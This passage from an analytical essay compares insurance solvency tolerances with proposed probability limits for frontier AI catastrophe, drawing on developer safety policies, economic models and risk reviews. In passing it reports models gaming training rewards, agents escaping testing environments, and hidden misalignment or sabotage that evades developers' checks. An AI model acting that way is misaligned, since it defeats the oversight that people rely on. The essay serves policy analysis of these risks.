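The other defence is that capital was never meant to be the only safeguard. Solvency II also requires insurers to govern themselves properly and to assess their own risks, including those that the standard formula leaves out. Supervisors act on these requirements, and the measures that EIOPA found most often when insurers ran into trouble included recovery plans, cash from shareholders, and stronger governance and risk management.

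This fits the finding that poor skills and weak governance are the most common causes of failure. That finding needs some caution because national supervisors reported the causes afterwards, and a supervisor who missed the warning signs or approved a poor model has some reason to blame the managers. But de Bandt and Overton reached a similar conclusion from other research, and it seems unlikely that both findings are entirely wrong.

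Bad management and too little capital can also contribute to the same failure. If a manager sets premiums too low, the insurer's capital absorbs the resulting loss as it would any other. The calibration partly allows for bad management because data on past claims include some of the losses it caused, but past share prices don't show whether an insurer's directors understand what they are buying.

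The defence therefore justifies the system of regulation better than it justifies the 0.5% figure. If governance rules deal with the main causes of failure, the 0.5% describes only the remaining causes, and nobody has stated a tolerated probability of failure from all causes. Suppose an insurer has a 0.5% annual chance of ruin from the risks in the formula, and another 0.5% from mismanagement bad enough to exhaust any realistic amount of capital. Its total annual chance of ruin is about 1%.

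Tightening the capital standard to one in 1,000 would require 20% more capital if losses are normally distributed, but would lower the total risk of insolvency only to 0.6%. Governance rules that halved the risk from bad managers would lower the total to 0.75% without any extra capital. Supervisors have no data to calibrate such rules either, so they would have to rely on inspecting the company and questioning its managers.

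## Catastrophe probabilities proposed for frontier AI

Insurance regulators publish the probability of ruin they tolerate, although they can hardly check whether insurers meet it. Frontier AI developers generally test what their models can do and describe the remaining risk in words, without stating the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. Researchers have proposed or derived such probabilities, ranging from one in 100 million a year to 97%.

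### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack with 1,000 deaths by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen, that triggers extra safety measures if a model has it. Koessler and colleagues also describe compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the weakest indicator of harm.

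Capabilities are also an imperfect guide to harm, which depends partly on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well society defends itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the risk threshold first and deriving capability thresholds from it using a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm.

Suppose the limit on added yearly risk is the 0.1 percentage points given above, and that ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon. Model A raises each group's chance of success by 0.005 percentage points, which adds 0.05 points to the yearly risk and is within the limit. Model B is more capable and raises each group's chance by 0.02 points, which adds 0.2 points and exceeds the limit. The capability threshold therefore lies between A and B. If safeguards stop 80% of attempts to misuse model B, the added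 risk falls to 0.04 points and the developer may release it.

The number of groups is the weakest part of the estimate. If 50 groups try instead of ten, model A adds 0.25 points and breaches the limit, even though its capabilities are the same. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, and to play a larger role if the estimates improve.

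They still see advantages in stating a number. A company that has committed to a limit cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps the company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and pathogens. But a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, much as an insurer has a reason to prefer an internal model that understates its risks. As one remedy, they suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, so that no single person controls the final figure.

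A risk threshold also means little unless it specifies which hazards, developers and period it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. For AI, a tolerated probability of one in 1,000 a year for the whole industry, divided equally among six developers and three types of catastrophe, would allow each developer one in 18,000 a year for each type. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month limit would suit the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

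### Why developers rely on capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but considers them hard to use at present. Aviation regulators can set a probability of catastrophic failure per flight-hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little historical data, may face kinds of failure nobody has seen, and cannot easily model how a whole society will respond to a new system. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise.

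This is a good reason to base tests on capabilities, because a developer can find out before release whether a model gives accurate instructions for making a toxin, but not how many people would follow them. It is a weaker reason for not stating a tolerated probability at all. A company that allows every model below some capability threshold accepts whatever risk those models pose, just as Europe's old insurance rules accepted whatever probability of ruin remained under a capital requirement of 18% of premiums.

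The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that companies usually decide in two steps. They first ask whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they ask whether their safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. A tolerated probability would be most useful in the second step, but companies instead judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

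Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. One approach is to use a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023. This is consistent, but it may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions. The alternative is to count only the risk that a new model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If six companies each release two models a year, and each model adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk of a catastrophe, every release stays under a limit of 0.1 points, but together they add 0.6 points every year.

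The Forum leaves the acceptable level of risk to public debate and "appropriate governance structures". Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it, but they want companies to start experimenting now.

### What the developers' own policies accept

Anthropic published the first policy of this type in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out the safeguards required to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In a later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Neither version specified what probability was acceptable.

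The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer makes that promise without regard to what competitors do. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it had a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it would still delay development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

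The industry-wide recommendations also rely on a "strong argument", which the developer should make. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument should be that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. For models with extensive access to sensitive systems, it should be that the models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic does not define "significantly" or "substantially" as a probability, or give a period over which to measure it.

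The numbers in the policy concern capabilities. One threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly partly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic can try to measure both, but neither indicates how likely a catastrophe would be once a model crosses the threshold.

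Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. An insurer's directors can choose a stricter standard than one in 200 but not a looser one, whereas no outside body sets such a limit for Anthropic's executives.

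Under OpenAI's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025, the test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection, but only after confirming that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google listed "critical capability levels" and warned that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. None of these criteria includes a tolerated probability. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough and could be built around a probability, though they don't have to be.

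### European and American rules

The European Union wrote 99.5% into its insurance law but has not chosen a figure for AI. Developers can voluntarily follow its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must base the tiers on capabilities and may add estimates of risk. It must also leave a safety margin and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company therefore chooses the standard, and the regulator can question its reasons.

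California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to assess such risks, but the law sets no numerical limit on their probability. Two companies could therefore comply even if one tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the other tolerated a one-in-100 chance.

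The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 seems to take a similar approach to governance. According to Reuters (December 2026), six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January 2027. The reported terms include no limit on the probability of harm, so an auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures but would have no common figure to compare the remaining risk with.

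### Figures borrowed from other hazards

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators in other industries had set acceptable risks by copying limits used elsewhere, while others had looked at the risks people already take or weighed costs against benefits. Many use the same limit on any one person's risk of death, one in a million a year. The one-in-200 standard spread among insurance bodies in a similar way.

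The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A regulator can apply these limits to human extinction without deciding how much worse extinction is than other disasters. If AI has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone this year, each person has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from it. That is ten times the regulator's upper limit for a nuclear plant.

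Most regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequencies that Koessler and colleagues report range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Reducing the most lenient of these in proportion to the number of deaths gives a limit of one in 8 trillion a year for an event that kills eight billion people. That is eight million times lower than the risk of extinction from natural causes, which the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts at about one in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year. No developer could show that it met such a limit, and regulators designed these rules for tunnels and chemical plants, not for threats to the whole species.

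Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a less extreme limit in December 2025. Commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, he called for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. This is a hundredth of Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk. An operating record could not demonstrate so low a risk, because the 3/n rule used earlier for insurers would require 300 million years without a failure. Nuclear engineers justify very low probability estimates by multiplying the failure rates of tested components. AI researchers have no comparable list of components. Russell's limit would therefore probably prevent the release of any system that might escape control until researchers understood such systems far better, a delay he would presumably accept.

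An older figure comes from the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In Pearl Buck's 1959 account, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use Compton's name for the probability that a race to build highly capable AI ends in a loss of control, and they want developers to estimate it before going ahead. Physicists could settle Compton's question by calculating how nuclei react at high temperatures, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

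### Trading extinction risk for growth

All these figures limit the harm but don't account for what society would gain by accepting more risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones includes that gain in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and reaches much higher tolerable probabilities.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society decides to use AI for T years and then stops, which ends both the growth and the danger. Expected welfare is

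exp(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀ exp(gT)

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the utility, or well-being, that people get from their consumption c at the end. A little more AI use is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the extra risk, so the best time to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about six in the United States today. With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right side is ten. Society should therefore start using AI, and stop once people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

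How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a parameter γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
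| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2.4% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the accepted risk from one in three to one in 23. People's ordinary choices provide some evidence about γ, but nobody has lived in a world where average consumption is 55 times today's. The one-in-three figure therefore depends on extrapolating far beyond the data, as actuaries do when they estimate a one-in-200 loss.

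The result is equally sensitive to the annual extinction risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the equation falls to five, which is below today's value of six, so society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ. The model therefore supports a high total risk only if the annual risk is modest compared with the growth.

Unlimited growth does not necessarily change this. Suppose AI offers infinite consumption in exchange for a single gamble with extinction. When γ is 1, well-being has no upper limit and society should accept any risk short of certainty. When γ is 2, well-being cannot exceed seven on the scale that sets today's well-being at six, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%. When γ is 3, the maximum acceptable risk is about 8%. Both maximums would be lower if ordinary growth would make people richer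 without AI.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. AI might help cure diseases, and an extra year of life does not lose its value the way an extra car does. In a simple version of the argument, people face a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1%. Their remaining lives are then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the figure rises to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. They should accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for this, even if AI adds nothing to their consumption. In Jones's fuller model, such gains in life expectancy also sharply raise the acceptable risk, including when γ is 2 or 3.

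This calculation counts only people alive now. Longer lives would benefit them, but extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If future generations together matter nine times as much as the extended lives of everyone now alive, the acceptable risk falls from 25% to 2.5%. If they matter 99 times as much, it falls to 0.25%. Choosing whom to count can therefore change the answer more than any of the economic assumptions. As in the cost formula for insurers, the tolerable probability approaches zero as the loss grows without limit.

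Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), examines how much society should pay to make AI safer. American regulators typically value preventing one expected death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases considered, even when he gives no weight to future generations. A society could therefore reasonably accept a risk of several per cent if it had no safer way to get AI's benefits, but accepting the same risk would be a bad mistake if it could pay to reduce it.

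### Bostrom's 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligence might be able to stop ageing.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability p and otherwise delivers this, it raises life expectancy as long as

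(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97%.

The break-even probability depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence goes well but has only a 10% chance of stopping ageing, average life expectancy after success is 176 years and the break-even probability falls to 77%. Someone who values the 500th year of life less than the 50th would accept a still lower probability of catastrophe. Bostrom also considers discounting and diminishing value for extra years, and still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

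The 97% compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A more realistic alternative is to build it later, once it is safer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and those people would miss the benefits of a delay. If the probability of catastrophe is 20% today, waiting a year is worthwhile for the people now alive if it lowers that probability by more than

0.75% × (1 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.0075) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

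Even someone who would accept a 97% risk if the choice were now or never should wait as long as safety research lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points a year. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in many cases, favouring quick progress towards the capability and then a brief pause before full deployment, when researchers have a real system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

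Bostrom deliberately sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people who already exist. A reader who thinks that preventing all future lives is a great loss has no reason to adopt the resulting probability, and giving those lives even modest weight lowers it greatly. Patients also choose risky surgery for themselves, whereas a company that releases a superintelligence would choose for eight billion people, including children with 80 years ahead of them and people who would refuse the risk.

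| Proposal or model | Harm | Probability accepted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Loss of control | 1 in 100 million | One year |
| Compton | Ignition of the atmosphere | About 3 in a million | One project |
| Jones, γ = 3 | Extinction | 2.4% | 2.4 years |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Extinction | 4.4% | 4.5 years |
| Jones, γ = 1 | Extinction | 33% | 40 years |
| Bostrom, simplest case | Death of everyone alive | 97% | One decision |

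### How recent estimates compare

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring.

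"High" doesn't specify a probability, but if it meant only 10% over three years, the annual probability would be about 3.5%, or 3.5 million times Russell's limit. That would also be too high in Jones's basic model if a takeover meant extinction, because consumption would have to grow by more than 20% a year to justify using AI at all. The risk would be acceptable only in models that give great weight to longer lives for people now alive, such as Bostrom's.

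Anthropic's published assessments are much more reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) finds a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models' own harmful actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The ratings don't show whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. The Bank of England's estimate that insurers' failure probability would rise from 0.5% to 0.6% was rough, but it gave MPs a specific increase to debate.

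The rating rests on a chain of verbal judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm. Several of the supporting arguments assume that models are unlikely to be able to hide bad behaviour from Anthropic's checks. If that assumption is wrong, those arguments all weaken together, much as a single crisis can ruin many insurers that looked independent.

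Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models in use in July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on any confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

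In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its rating of the risk from automated AI research as "very low". In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the label for the risk but disagreed about whether the models had passed the capability threshold, even though developers prefer such thresholds because they are supposed to be easier to measure than risk.

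Christiano's warning is compatible with METR's best guess, because METR assessed particular models on a particular date and Christiano was talking about the next three years. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, it will rise as models improve unless safeguards improve too. A "low" rating from July 2026 therefore provides little evidence about the models of 2028, even if it was correct at the time.

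## What the insurance practice implies for an AI tolerance

The 0.5% in European insurance rules is the tolerated probability that one insurer becomes insolvent within one year. Legislators chose it, insurers report on it, and supervisors act when an insurer's capital falls short. Anyone who applies the percentage to frontier AI has to decide the event, the scope, the period and these responsibilities again, and some of those decisions matter more than the percentage.

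### An event that comes before the harm

Solvency II limits an insurer's probability of insolvency to 0.5%, and an insolvent insurer can often still pay its policyholders. Most proposals for AI limit the probability of the harm itself, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of control. A 0.5% limit on the harm is weaker than a 0.5% limit on an earlier event that only sometimes leads to it.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American nuclear regulators require operators to keep each reactor's yearly risk of core damage below one in 10,000, and its yearly risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. If a reactor is exactly at both limits, one core-damage accident in 100 leads to a large release. A country with 100 such reactors would expect core damage about once a century and a large release once in 10,000 years.

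An AI regulator could set one limit for escapes, in which a model gets past its developer's barriers, and a much lower one for catastrophes. Escapes happen often enough for a regulator to count them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to a report that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments.

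If a developer has 80 escapes a year and its limit for catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year, no more than one escape in 800,000 may end in catastrophe. With two escapes a year, the limit would be one in 20,000. Nobody can yet measure the probability that an escape ends in catastrophe, but an auditor can count escapes and check whether they are becoming rarer. A limit on escapes would still miss some dangers, such as a terrorist misusing a publicly released model.

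### Five developers over ten years

If five developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.995^(5 × 10) ≈ 22%

The result depends heavily on whether the 0.5% applies to the whole industry, to a company or to a model.

| What the 0.5% applies to | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
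|---|---|
| All developers together, each year | 4.9% |
| Each of five developers, each year | 22% |
| Each new model, if five developers release four a year each | 63% |

Joint failures make matters worse for insurance, but they lower the probability of a catastrophe that nobody recovers from, because one failure is enough to cause it. If all five developers had the same flaw and could only fail at the same moment, the ten-year probability would be 4.9%, compared with 22% if they failed independently. The bigger worry about links between developers is that competition may lead each of them to take more risk.

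A regulator can avoid the problem of adding up by choosing the total first. If the whole industry may run a risk of one in 10,000 over ten years, each developer's yearly share is

0.0001 / (5 × 10) = 0.000002

or two in a million, which is 2,500 times as strict as 0.5%. By the 3/n rule used earlier for insurers, five developers would need 300,000 years without a catastrophe to demonstrate it. If five more companies start building frontier models, everyone's share falls to one in a million, and the existing developers have to become twice as safe because of their new competitors. An insurer's capital requirement does not work like this. It stays the same when a rival opens next door.

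The choice of period also matters more for AI. An insurer that survives a bad year can raise new capital, so an annual limit makes sense. An irreversible catastrophe allows no such recovery, so the total risk over the whole period matters. Dividing that total evenly between years may not suit a technology that keeps becoming more powerful. If the industry's risk doubled every year and added up to one in 10,000 over a decade, it would be about one in 10 million in the first year and one in 20,000 in the tenth. The industry would meet its ten-year limit but exceed an even annual limit of one in 100,000 from the eighth year on. A regulator who allowed this would be relying on a forecast of how fast the risk grows, and seven years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence about the risk in the eighth.

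### Who sets the limit

Behrens and Özcan, writing for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove they meet it. AI developers set their own limits, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice. Their survey of developers' policies dates from October 2024, but the European code and the Californian law described earlier still let the company choose the acceptable probability.

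Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and observe that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable. Such a law can make a developer keep its promises, but the developer wrote those promises itself. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

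Governments have chosen acceptable levels of risk in several ways. The American nuclear regulator decided that a power plant should be no more dangerous to its neighbours than other ways of generating energy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as traffic accidents. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects. Behrens and Özcan conclude that the choice is largely a judgement about trade-offs.

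None of these methods transfers easily to AI. Regulators have no established alternative to superintelligence whose death rate they could use as a benchmark. A driver who accepts the risk of a crash is not risking everyone else's life, and a patient who takes a risky drug hopes to be cured by it, but a frontier model could endanger people who never use it, in countries whose governments had no say. FWU's customers outside Luxembourg had a mild version of this problem, since their protection depended on another country's rules.

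### When the loss has no price

The cost formula for insurers gave the best probability of ruin as cs/L, where L is the loss to society. AI developers do not hold capital against a catastrophe, but cs is, more generally, the yearly cost of cutting the risk to about 37% of its present level, whether through capital, more testing or slower releases. Suppose this reduction costs the AI industry $10 billion a year.

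| Loss from a catastrophe | Best annual probability |
|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 1 in 200 |
| $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output | 1 in 10,000 |
| $80,000 trillion, or eight billion deaths at $10 million each | 1 in 8 million |
| 100 times as much, to include future generations | 1 in 800 million |

With these invented costs, the European 0.5% would suit a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion. If safety were ten times as expensive, every probability in the table would be ten times as high, so the cost of safety matters as much as the size of the loss.

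The lower rows are less meaningful than they look. The $10 million per death is a value for small risks spread over many people. Multiplying it by everyone alive gives a sum hundreds of times larger than the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that much, and there would be no survivors to compensate. If L has no upper limit, the formula gives a tolerable probability of zero, which doesn't help a regulator decide about a real model.

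The formula also assumes that another $10 billion always reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion, but there may be some risk that no amount of spending removes. The decision would then be whether to build the system at all, which depends on benefits that the formula leaves out. If the risk of extinction could not be reduced below 0.1% a year, and extinction is valued as a loss of $80,000 trillion, the expected loss would be $80 trillion a year. To justify that, AI would need to bring benefits worth most of today's world output each year.

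When insurers can't price a risk profitably, they stop covering it. Inside Track x (Re)Insurance's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), a memo by senior British and European insurance professionals, describes how companies respond to growing climate risk by first raising prices, then restricting cover and finally withdrawing, which leaves the losses to others. Insurers could protect themselves from AI catastrophes in the same way, but withdrawing would not make the catastrophes any less likely.

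### Planetary solvency

Actuaries have tried to extend the idea of solvency from companies to society as a whole, though for climate and nature risks rather than AI. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, proposes a framework for managing these risks globally. In a web summary, also titled *Planetary Solvency*, the IFoA warns that the world economy could lose half its GDP between 2070 and 2090 without immediate action on climate change.

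The launch slides for the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* (2025) stress that nothing can substitute for the services ecosystems provide. The comparison with an insurer is weakest here, because a supervisor can let an insurer fail knowing that another company can take over its policies, whereas no other planet can take over the supply of food and water. Similarly, nothing could replace what humanity would lose in a catastrophe that ended human control over AI.

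Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard* presents risks as colours and short descriptions. It rates both climate and nature amber for their present position and red for their trajectory. AI assessments could also rate present risk and trajectory separately. METR rated the risk from the models of July 2026 "low", and a second rating could have indicated where that risk was heading.

But a red rating does not automatically trigger any action. In Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*, David King of the Climate Crisis Advisory Group calls on policymakers to carry out a "Planetary Solvency recovery plan". Governments have no equivalent of the insurance supervisor, to whom an insurer must submit its recovery plan and who can eventually close the insurer.

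Later IFoA work describes how shocks could combine. IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* (2026) announces a report on how poor soils and scarce water reduce harvests while extreme weather and trade disruption push food prices up further. Actuarial Post's *Ocean Maelstrom* covers a scenario in which ocean, climate and geopolitical risks spread through financial markets and pensions. Scenarios probably suit AI better than a solvency ratio would, because a government can find out whether its hospitals would keep working during a particular AI-assisted cyberattack without knowing how likely the attack is.

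### Using 0.5% as a ceiling

If society won't let an insurer run more than a 0.5% risk of ruin, it seems odd to accept a higher risk of something far worse. The cost formula supports this argument because, all else equal, the best probability falls as the loss grows.

A larger loss may be worth risking at a higher probability if the potential benefit is also larger. A patient can reasonably accept a 5% risk of dying in an operation that might save their life, yet refuse a 0.5% risk of losing their savings for a slightly better interest rate. Jones and Bostrom arrive at tolerable probabilities far above 0.5% because they count very large benefits from AI. The European Commission also never estimated what an insurer's failure costs, so we can't infer from its 0.5% how much risk society would accept for a loss a thousand times as large.

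Aviation and nuclear power are better comparisons, since their failures kill people. Behrens and Özcan report that American aviation rules aim to keep critical system failures below one per billion flight hours. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, that means a chance below three in a million per year, and a crash would kill hundreds of people, while an AI catastrophe could kill billions. France tolerates a one-in-100,000 chance of failure per reactor per year. A 0.5% ceiling for AI catastrophes would be extremely lax by these standards.

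The argument is most useful for putting the burden of justification on anyone who wants to accept a 2% chance of catastrophe. They should have to explain which benefits are worth that risk and why there is no safer way to get them. An official ceiling of 0.5% could do harm, because developers might treat it as an allowance. If five developers each used it in full, the ten-year risk would return to 22%.

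### From failed insurers to failed AI

Insurance supervisors openly accept some failures, which might suggest that AI regulators should too. Behrens and Özcan give the best reason for a tolerance above zero. They argue that only a complete ban would eliminate the risk from advanced AI, and that a ban would also sacrifice its benefits. People who would have been cured with AI's help would die under a ban. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and reactors accept some risk for similar reasons, and someone who demands zero risk from AI has to explain why AI is different.

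Insurance supervisors accept the failure of single companies inside a system that survives them. The 0.5% is the tolerated probability that one company fails, not that the whole industry and its guarantee schemes collapse. The closest AI equivalent of a failed insurer is a developer that goes bankrupt, or a product that harms some of its customers before the company withdraws it. Insurance is a reasonable precedent for tolerating failures of this kind.

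Insurance practice is a poor precedent for risking a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Policyholders receive cover in return for the risk that their insurer fails, and they can often choose a different insurer. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill will have made no comparable choice. Tolerating a small probability of catastrophe may still be right, but the justification has to come from the benefits of AI and the dangers of doing without AI.

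### A number that nobody can verify

A number that nobody can check, like Bailey's 0.6%, may still improve a debate. Two people who both call a risk "low" may mean one in 100 and one in a million, and they will not discover that they disagree until they use numbers. Without numbers, nobody could notice either that a modest-looking limit for each developer adds up to a 22% risk for the world.

One danger is that developers will treat the number as permission to take any risk below it. A developer that estimates its risk at half the limit has little reason to reduce it further. British nuclear regulation avoids this by relying less on fixed limits. The operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it achieves, and must make that case to the regulator.

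It is harder to stop developers from choosing convenient estimates. Suppose the limit is one in 5,000 and a model's true risk is one in 1,000. Three assessors each independently overestimate or underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, with equal probability. If the developer can choose which estimate to submit, the model has an 87.5% chance of passing. If the regulator requires all three estimates to be below the limit, that chance falls to 12.5%, but so does the chance of passing for a model with a true risk of one in 10,000, which ought to pass. Using the geometric mean of the three estimates (the cube root of their product) works better. The riskier model still has a 12.5% chance of passing, while the safer one has a 50% chance, so the regulator would still reject the safer model half the time.

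Actuarial Post quotes a similar complaint about "over reliance on benign risk model results" in climate modelling. A strict limit also achieves little if the regulator doesn't receive the evidence. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, and Behrens and Özcan note that investigators found Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks.

These objections are most serious if an estimate below the limit is enough for a release. A regulator could instead block any model whose estimate is above the limit and still require other checks for any model below it. Insurers are already regulated this way, since one with plenty of capital must still meet governance rules. Even an unreliable estimate then has some value, because a developer has a strong incentive to produce a low one, and if it still cannot get below the limit, it has a weak case for release.

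### What could trigger early intervention

An AI regulator would need a signal that comes well before a catastrophe, just as a breach of the SCR comes before an insurer's ruin. The regulator would also have to act on that signal much faster than an insurer writes a recovery plan.

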